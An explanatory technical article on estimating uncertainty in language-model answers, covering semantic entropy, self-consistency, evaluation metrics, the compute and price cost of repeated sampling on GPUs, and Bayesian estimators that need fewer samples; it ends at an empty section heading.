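# The compute cost of estimating uncertainty in language models, and cheaper substitutes for repeated sampling

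## How disagreement among repeated answers measures uncertainty

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce fluent text whether or not it is correct. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The best-known method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that this usually takes five to ten answers, which raises the computing cost by a similar factor. That is a serious expense for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so researchers have developed methods that need less computation. Some use fewer answers, some compute a score from the one answer the user receives anyway, and others train a small predictor to estimate how much the answers would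 have disagreed. Researchers still judge all of these methods against the original one.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network runs once over the text so far (one forward pass) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. After "The capital of Scotland is", the token "Edinburgh" might get most of the probability and "Glasgow" a little, so the model would occasionally answer Glasgow.

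In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) represent a model's possible answers as a tree. Each node is a partial answer, each branch has the probability of one next token, and a complete answer, or generation, is a path from the root to a leaf. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before each token is picked. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, a high one spreads it out, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature effectively means measuring the uncertainty of a different language model.

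A service can use an uncertainty score to decide whether to withhold an answer, show it with a warning, run a search before replying, or pass the case to a person. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had the first three uses in mind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, recommends their method as a safety gate in clinical workflows. These uses need little more than a threshold above which the service acts.

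Models can also decline to answer of their own accord, and some do so far more often than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them 3,000 open-answer questions without access to tools (methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its "hallucination rate", defined in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so it is higher than the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Gemini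 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which means it answered about one question in twenty wrongly.

### Why the probability of the answer is not enough

The obvious uncertainty score is the probability the model computes for each answer it writes, or the entropy of the distribution over possible answers. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Both scores have a problem, because the model spreads its probability over strings of words, and many strings mean the same thing.

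*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second string were "Rome". But "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.33.

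An answer's probability also falls as it gets longer, even if the model is equally confident in each token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probability per token. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction and acknowledge that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. It also doesn't account for answers that say the same thing in different words.

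### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues proposed computing the entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. The first step is to draw N independent answers to the same prompt, usually ten, at a temperature above zero. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more but also makes them worse. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the method was not especially sensitive to such details.

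The second step groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, given the question (two-way entailment). To test this, the method uses a small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. The model receives the question along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" implies nothing on its own. The method takes the answers in order and compares each new one with one member of every existing group. If the implication holds both ways, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. Comparing with one member is enough because all the answers in a group have the same meaning.

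Requiring each answer to imply the other separates vague answers from precise ones. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but the reverse does not hold. This rule is sometimes too strict. One question in the study by Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others 1 October 1998, so the procedure put them in separate groups and the score indicated uncertainty about a good answer. But when Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, the classifier had correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

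The third step is to compute the entropy. If group k contains nₖ of the N answers, and there are K groups, then

pₖ = nₖ / N

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, so the group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The values of −p ln p for these groups are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Self-consistency is a simpler score that measures the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, here 0.6.

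The formula in Kossen and colleagues divides the count by K, the number of groups, instead of N. This is apparently a slip, since with K = 3 the example would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33, which sum to more than 1.

Entropy and self-consistency usually move together, but they can put questions in a different order:

| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Self-consistency |
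| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 0.6 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

Semantic entropy and self-consistency can disagree about which set of answers is more uncertain. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a split of 6, 3 and 1, which suggests less uncertainty, but it also has lower self-consistency, which suggests more. Semantic entropy is also computed for the question as a whole, while self-consistency can be computed for a particular answer. If the user receives an answer from the group of 3, the entropy is still 0.90, but the share of samples that agree with that answer is only 0.3.

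The counting formula is the "discrete" version of the score. Kuhn and colleagues originally weighted each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added the discrete version and found that it performs about as well. Because it only uses counts, it works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose token probabilities are private.

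### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

To test an uncertainty score, researchers take questions with known answers, mark the model's replies right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got the higher scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin and 1 is perfect. (The sentence that explains it in Kuhn and colleagues has right and wrong the other way round.)

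Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve) depends on how common errors are. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, a threshold might flag 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 right ones. That catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which looks good on an ROC curve, but 70% of the flags are false alarms. A useless score has a PR-AUC equal to the error rate, 0.05 here, so PR-AUC figures from easy and hard datasets are not directly comparable.

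For a service that plans to withhold doubtful answers, the risk-coverage curve is the most relevant measure. Coverage is the share of questions the service still answers, and risk is the error rate among those. Farquhar and colleagues instead report accuracy on the most confident X% of questions, and summarise it as the area under that curve. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model solve grade-school maths problems and ranked its solutions with a score that needs only one answer per problem. Keeping only the more confident half reduced the error rate from 15.6% to 6.8%, but about three quarters of the discarded answers were right.

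Calibration is a different property, the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. For example, a calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins.

A score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be useless as a probability. If every right answer gets a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, the AUROC is 1, but the scores are meaningless as probabilities. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a score of 70%, calibration is perfect but the AUROC is only 0.5. Semantic entropy is not a probability. It is measured in nats, and its only upper limit is set by the number of samples. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues,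 2026), a survey of several dozen methods, therefore lists it among the scores that researchers evaluate by ranking. Kuhn and colleagues also evaluated it by ranking, because testing the model's probabilities directly would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which nobody can compute.

Self-consistency is easier to misread, because a score of 0.6 looks like a 60% chance of being right. Ding tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) by drawing 265,000 samples, fifty per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The rank correlation between self-consistency and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so the score is somewhat informative about correctness but far from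 a probability. To display "85% sure", a service has to fit a conversion from score to probability on questions with known answers, and check that it still holds on its own users' questions.

### The experiments behind the method

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the openly available OPT models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it has a passage to read. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer, which is a fairly crude test. With the largest model and ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It outperformed entropy over strings, with and without the correction for length, and a method that asks the model whether its proposed answer is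 true.

On TriviaQA, the model's repeated answers to a question had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the distinct meanings is enough to get an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, where the passage keeps answers closer together, the averages are 1.77 and 1.27. Counting gets an AUROC of only 0.66 there, and the entropy formula improves on it.

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader version of the test. They used six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple maths problems. They asked for full-sentence answers and withheld all supporting passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged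 an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but far from reliable. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the score puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. These models are also all small by 2026 standards, and Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model seemed to work better as models got larger and might catch up.

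Longer texts must first be broken into individual claims, since two biographies of the same person can mention different things without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and broke them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy over those answers together with the original claim. They then averaged the entropy across the claim's questions to get its score. This method identified false claims better than two versions of asking GPT-4 directly, though the comparison covered only 150 claims.

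More recent evidence still favours disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, though not this exact formula. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two methods that did best overall measure the similarity between pairs of sampled answers without sorting the answers into groups. The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering, so a result on trivia may not hold for code.

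### Wrong answers that never vary

If all ten answers make the same false claim, they form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is zero and the self-consistency is 1.0. A correct answer repeated ten times gets the same scores. Drawing more samples does not distinguish the two cases if the model gives the same answer every time.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly restricted their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary in that a different random seed would have produced something else. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They excluded misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. They also argued that confabulations were the main kind of error at the time. The classifier trained on internal activations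 could in principle detect other kinds, but it still performed worse than semantic entropy.

That argument is weaker for larger models, because repeated sampling can catch a smaller share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 for every wrong greedy answer, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

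In these tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The lower range follows almost directly from the definition, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the repeated answers agree. The AUROC can drop below 0.5 because some correct answers vary when repeated, which gives them higher semantic entropy than the errors. The number of self-consistent errors at each model size is a more informative finding.

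Stronger models fit the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several frontier models on the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. On an official test of 77 questions, the five answers were identical for 92–97% of questions, and the models repeated their few mistakes all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, majority voting over five answers corrected GPT-5 on just 18. Small models gave five identical answers only 35–45% of the time, and majority voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. The multiple-choice format makes agreement easier than in free text, but the contrast between strong and weak models does not depend on it.

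Part of the cause seems to be the further training that developers usually give a model after its initial training on text. This further training uses human preferences between answers, and it narrows the range of what the model writes. Liu, an independent researcher, drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so on those questions semantic entropy is always zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the share only to 38%. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base version, before the further training, and 28.5% in the finished version. It was much lower in other model families, at 5.5% for a small LLaMA model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The 40% also depends on the grouping method, which used overlap in wording; grouping by similarity of embeddings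 (numerical representations of meaning) gave 79%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B is hard to dismiss. Any low-compute predictor trained to reproduce semantic entropy also learns from these uninformative zeros.

Rewording the question also does little to expose errors that a model repeats consistently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two models on questions from a professional finance exam, asking each question in three wordings with the same meaning. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, which is enough to pass a typical filter. In nearly 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three wordings. A model can also give a wrong answer consistently even when it has the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked at cases where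 a model has the correct answer but gives a false one in a slightly different setting. For a Mistral model in one such setting, about 20% of the false answers had a probability above the cut-off for certainty, and some of the study's examples also had low semantic entropy.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model is more promising, because errors that one model repeats consistently tend to be specific to that model. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had repeated a wrong answer every time. Llama consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

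## What repeated sampling costs to run

Drawing ten answers takes about ten times the computing resources of drawing one for some queries, but far less for others. To answer an ordinary query, a model has to read the prompt, write the answer, and hold data about both in memory until the answer is finished. Full sampling, which means drawing several independent generations and scoring their disagreement, repeats the writing but can share the reading and some of the memory. It also requires checking which answers mean the same thing.

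### Reading, writing and memory

A language model processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer of the same length. As Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens together in one forward pass, using large matrix multiplications that suit graphics processors (GPUs). A 2,000-token prompt therefore takes about one forward pass, while a 200-token answer, generated one token at a time, takes about 200. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, timed both phases for OPT-2.7B, a small open model, with 161-token prompts and 338-token answers. Processing the prompt took less than 5% of the time at every batch size they tried.

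For each token it reads or writes, the model computes two sets of vectors, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. It stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. Kwon and colleagues report that in OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, the cache takes up 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

Ten answers to one question start from the same prompt, so the server can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them for every answer, which is called prefix caching. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks and counts how many answers use each one. Before writing to a block that other answers still use, vLLM copies it. The answers therefore share the cache for the whole prompt except, at most, its last block.

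Sharing saves a limited amount of memory because each sample still needs its own space for the answer. In Kwon and colleagues' tests with OPT-13B, it saved 6.1–9.8% of cache memory on Alpaca, a set of short instructions. It saved 16.2–30.5% on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose prompts are on average 8.4 times as long.

### How the multiplier depends on length

Suppose a prompt has P tokens, an answer has T tokens, and the service draws K extra samples that share the prompt. Compared with a single answer, the number of tokens processed rises by a factor of

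(P + (K + 1)T) / (P + T) = 1 + K × T / (P + T)

On the right-hand side, T / (P + T) is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary query, and repeated sampling multiplies only that share. The factor is close to 1 when the prompt is much longer than the answer, and it approaches K + 1 in the opposite case.

Kossen and colleagues generated one answer with greedy decoding, then sampled ten more at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, so K was 10. A service that shows the user one of the ten samples doesn't need the separate greedy answer, so K is 9. The examples below use K = 10.

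In one example, a user asks a question about a document, with a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer. The answer is only 9% of the tokens, so ten extra samples that reuse the processed prompt raise the total from 2,200 to 4,200, a factor of 1.9. In another, a reasoning model receives a 200-token problem and writes 5,000 tokens, nearly all of them a reasoning trace (the working before the final answer). Ten extra samples raise that total from 5,200 to 55,200, a factor of 10.6.

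Counting input and output tokens equally understates the cost of the first example, because output tokens cost more. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. If an output token costs c times as much as an input token, T becomes cT in the formula. At these prices, c = 5, so the answer accounts for a third of the bill in the first example, and the factor is 4.3.

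| | 2,000-token prompt, 200-token answer | 200-token prompt, 5,000-token trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens for one answer | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| Tokens with ten extra samples, shared prompt | 4,200 (1.9 times) | 55,200 (10.6 times) |
| Price of one answer | $0.024 | $0.202 |
| Price with ten extra samples, shared prompt | $0.104 (4.3 times) | $2.202 (10.9 times) |
| Price of eleven separate calls, nothing shared | $0.264 (11 times) | $2.218 (11 times) |

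The ratio of output price to input price matters less than the lengths of the input and output. OpenAI lists chat-latest at $5 for input and $30 for output, a ratio of six. That ratio raises the factor in the first example to 4.75 and hardly changes the factor in the second.

A developer who calls a commercial model may have to send eleven separate requests. If the requests share no computation, they cost 11 times as much as one, whatever the lengths of the prompt and answers. Caching the prompt avoids most of the extra cost. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store a prompt for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back. If the storage price replaces the ordinary input price, eleven calls for the first example cost $0.116, or 4.8 times the price of one uncached call. The later calls can use the cache only after the first call has read the prompt, so they have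 to wait for it.

Caching saves very little compute for reasoning models, since almost all their tokens are output. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) estimate that sampling-based methods take 10 to 20 times the compute of a single answer, and a single reasoning trace already runs to thousands of tokens. Their own baselines used ten samples, which took roughly ten times the compute for generation. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) describe compute as growing about linearly with the number of generations, and sort methods by whether they need several generations, one, part of one or none. The linear estimate is correct for generating output, but it overstates the total compute when the prompt is long and the answer is short.

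Some list prices are lower for customers who can wait. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. These discounts lower the cost of collecting samples in advance to train a cheaper predictor, but they don't help with scoring an answer while a user waits.

### Why an extra sample is sometimes nearly free

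A customer can use list prices to calculate what sampling costs. For the company that owns the hardware, the cost of one more sample depends on how busy the GPUs are, because of the way they generate tokens.

To write a token, a GPU has to move all of the model's weights from its main memory to its processing units. OPT-13B's weights take up 26 GB. Zhao and Flanigan (2026) ran the experiments in *Read Once, Answer Many* on an A100 GPU that reads 2.0 terabytes per second, so moving 26 GB takes at least 13 milliseconds. So one user could get at most about 77 tokens per second from OPT-13B on that GPU, however fast its arithmetic was.

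*SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) lists its H100 GPUs at 989 trillion operations per second and 1.62 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 610 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token for a single user needs only about one operation per byte of weights (a multiplication and an addition for each two-byte weight), so the processing units are idle nearly all the time while data loads from memory.

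Servers reduce this waste by batching. They compute the next token of many generations in the same forward pass, so the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. But it must also read each generation's own cache of keys and values. Suppose OPT-13B is generating near the end of a 2,048-token sequence. For one generation, the GPU reads 26 GB of weights and 1.6 GB of cache, or 27.6 GB. For eleven generations, it reads 26 GB of weights and 17.6 GB of cache, or 43.6 GB. It produces eleven tokens instead of one with only 1.6 times the memory traffic.

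In a 2025 study, Recasens and colleagues found that the time OPT-2.7B took to process a batch stayed nearly constant up to 32 requests, then rose to about six times its starting value at the largest batch. In a separate test on simulated live traffic, throughput rose from 225 tokens per second with one request at a time to 7,607 with 256 at a time. Throughput grew 33.8-fold while the number of simultaneous requests grew 256-fold, so each request ran more than seven times slower.

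Recasens and colleagues found that throughput levels off at large batch sizes because the GPU is still waiting for memory, not because its arithmetic capacity is used up, as engineers had often assumed. In the attention step, where the model reads the stored keys and values, more than half of the processing cycles stalled for lack of data. Batching doesn't help there because each generation reads a different cache. They add in their 2026 study that the limit depends on the total number of tokens in progress as well as the number of requests, so ten extra reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each bring a GPU to its limit much sooner than ten short answers.

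So ten extra samples may add little to the running time on an idle GPU, but on a full one they take capacity from other users roughly in proportion to their length. Both studies used small models, mostly under 14 billion parameters in the detailed tests, and the turning point will be different for a large model spread over many GPUs. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has a strong incentive to keep its GPUs full, so it should probably plan for extra samples to reduce the capacity available to other users.

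Prefix caching also saves less than the token count suggests. The server doesn't have to recompute the prompt's keys and values, but Zhao and Flanigan point out that every generation still reads them from memory at every step. In the document example, one 200-token answer requires about 200 readings of the prompt's cache, and eleven such answers require about 2,200.

Parallel Prompting puts several questions about one document into a single request and generates all the answers side by side. A mask prevents each answer from using the text of the others, and the GPU reads the document's cache roughly once per step for the whole request. With CodeLlama-7B on an A100, this was 3.7 times as fast as a standard server with prefix caching, for documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and 64 to 256 questions per document. On models with grouped-query attention, which stores fewer keys and values per token,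 the speedup was only 1.3 to 1.9 times. The speedup was also smaller when the answers were long.

Zhao and Flanigan tested different questions about the same document, not repeated answers to one question. In both cases the generations share a document, but each reading of it would serve only ten samples instead of 256 questions, so the gain would likely be smaller. Still, Zhao and Flanigan's results mean that 1.9 is too low a cost estimate for the document example on a busy server, even before considering prices.

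### Waiting time and capacity

A server can generate ten answers in parallel, so the user's waiting time (latency) may rise only slightly compared with generating one. But the same hardware can serve fewer users (its capacity falls), because each sample takes up memory and a place in the batch.

In the set-up in Kwon and colleagues, OPT-13B's weights leave about 12 GB of a 40 GB A100's memory for the cache, enough for 15,700 tokens. OPT models cannot handle sequences longer than 2,048 tokens, so the figures here assume a model that needs the same memory but has no such limit. The GPU could hold seven queries like the document example. With ten extra samples per query, it could hold three queries if the samples for each one shared the prompt's cache. Without sharing, the eleven generations for a single query would need 24,200 tokens and would not fit. For the reasoning example, the GPU could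 hold three ordinary queries, but the eleven traces for one query would need three and a half times its entire cache. The server would have to spread them over several GPUs or generate them in turns, which would also raise latency. Newer models with grouped-query attention need less memory per token, which raises all these limits but does not change the proportions.

When GPU memory runs out, vLLM pauses the requests that arrived last, so heavy sampling for one user can delay another user's answer. It either moves the paused requests' cache to CPU memory or discards it and recomputes it later. It pauses and resumes all samples of one request together.

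Even with plenty of hardware, repeated sampling adds some delay, because the disagreement score isn't complete until the slowest sample finishes, and reasoning traces can differ a lot in length. Chat services normally display an answer while the model is still writing it. A service that wants to withhold doubtful answers has to give that up, or else show the answer immediately and add a warning afterwards. A service can pay for faster samples, but Anthropic, for example, charges twice the normal price for each sample run in a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

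### Checking which answers agree

The remaining computation is the entailment test that groups answers for semantic entropy. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 checks. The procedure rarely needs that many, since it compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If all ten answers agree, it compares nine pairs, which takes 18 checks. It compares all 45 pairs only when every answer has a different meaning, and even then it can skip the second direction whenever the first one fails. The test therefore takes the most computation on questions where the model is least certain.

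The compute needed to check pairs of answers depends on which model does the checking. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa-Large, a classifier with about 0.4 billion parameters, for short answers, and GPT-3.5 for full sentences. Multiplying each model's parameters by the tokens it processes gives a rough comparison. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens and the question has 50, so each check covers 450 tokens. Ninety checks with the small classifier then take about 12% as much arithmetic as writing ten extra answers with a 70-billion-parameter model. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes the answers, the checks take slightly more arithmetic than the writing. They should still finish sooner, because the classifier processes each pair in one forward pass and can run many pairs together.

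The checks cost more with a large commercial model. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model on OpenAI's list, costs $2 per million input tokens, so ninety checks of 450 tokens come to $0.081 for input alone. In the document example, the ten extra samples cost $0.080 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the checks would double the cost of the uncertainty score. If all the answers agreed, the 18 checks would cost less than two cents.

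Tasks with a fixed answer format, such as multiple-choice questions or numerical problems, avoid nearly all of this computation because a program can compare the answers directly. Reasoning traces do not add to the checking as long as the service compares only the final answers.

### The cost at the scale of a large service

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them asked one question a week like the document example, ten extra samples per question would add 2.4 trillion written tokens a week. These would cost $96 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price and $24 million at GPT-6.2 Sol's. With questions like the reasoning example, the samples would add 60 trillion tokens a week, which would cost $2.4 billion at Astra's price and $600 million at Sol's. OpenAI's own costs are lower than these figures if it makes a profit at list prices,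 but most users presumably ask more than one question a week.

Comparing token traffic avoids the problem of prices. If each user asked one fully sampled reasoning question a week, the resulting 60 trillion tokens would come to about 6 billion a minute. When ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that developers and businesses were sending more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its APIs. The sampled questions would therefore add up to two-fifths as many tokens as that traffic.

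Google handles a similar volume. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. Full sampling with shared prompts would raise the total to about 61 billion if every request had the proportions of the document example, and to 340 billion if every request had those of the reasoning example. At 40% growth per quarter, ordinary demand would reach the first total in about six months and the second in 21 months. Sampling only the queries marked as doubtful by a score that takes less compute would reduce the increase in proportion to the tokens avoided.

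## Getting a stable estimate from fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce the compute used by full sampling is to draw fewer answers. But estimates of semantic entropy become less accurate with fewer answers, because the sample misses some of the meanings the model could have produced. Researchers have tried to compensate by using better statistical methods, steering the model away from answers it has already given, and having the model evaluate its own answers.

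### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Suppose a model's answers to a question have three possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. A sample of two answers can only give a score of 0 if they agree or 0.69 if they differ. They agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so the average estimate is 0.37. Larger samples get closer, but their average is still too low:

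| Answers sampled | Chance of missing the rarest meaning | Average estimate (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.78 |

The counting formula assigns zero probability to any meaning missing from the sample, which lowers the estimate. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues raise the same objection to the usual estimates in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

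The bias lowers scores more for questions with many rare meanings, so it can change the ranking of questions and therefore the AUROC. A bias that lowered every score equally would change neither. Small samples also produce many ties. With a single answer, every question scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

### Starting from a prior over meanings

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to compensate for a small sample. The method starts with a prior, an assumption about which distributions over meanings are plausible, and updates it with each answer. It needs each answer's meaning group and the probability of its exact wording, so it only works where token probabilities are available.

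If there are K possible meanings, the prior works like adding α imaginary answers to each one (α is 0.5 in most of their experiments). After N real answers, with cⱼ of them in group j, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σⱼ [(cⱼ + α) / (N + Kα)] × ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With K = 3, the estimate is 0.59 nats instead of 0 when two answers agree. It falls to 0.29 when ten answers all agree, because the evidence outweighs the prior.

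In practice K is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues record how many meanings appear for each of 200 training questions, then average the estimate over the values of K that fit the answers sampled so far.

The wording probabilities also constrain the estimate, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct wordings in the sample combined. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, and with K = 3 the entropy cannot exceed 0.23. The method rules out distributions that break these limits and averages over the rest. This takes little computation. In the experiments, estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, after over a week of generating answers on an A100 GPU.

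The method also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy estimate itself is. A service can keep sampling until the variance falls below a chosen limit, so easy questions get few samples and hard ones get more. (The inequality for this rule is printed the wrong way round in the paper.)

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B on four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and SVAMP (simple maths problems). With a fixed number of samples per question, the Bayesian method's AUROC averaged 0.70 with one sample, 0.75 with two, 0.78 with five and 0.80 with ten. The counting formula averaged 0.50 with one sample, 0.68 with two and 0.76 with five, so the Bayesian method helps most when there are only one or two samples.

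When the number of samples could vary by question, Ciosek and colleagues needed on average 59% as many generations as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. The journal abstract of their paper, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, gives 53%.

The results were weaker on Mistral, the largest of the three models, where the method needed at least three samples to beat simpler scores. On Natural Questions, asking Mistral whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the Bayesian estimate with one sample and 0.71 with two. Long answers are likely to be a problem too, because any one wording of a 200-token answer has such a tiny probability that the wording constraint has almost no effect. Stopping early also means drawing samples one after another or in small batches, which takes longer than drawing them all at once.

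### Estimating how many meanings are missing

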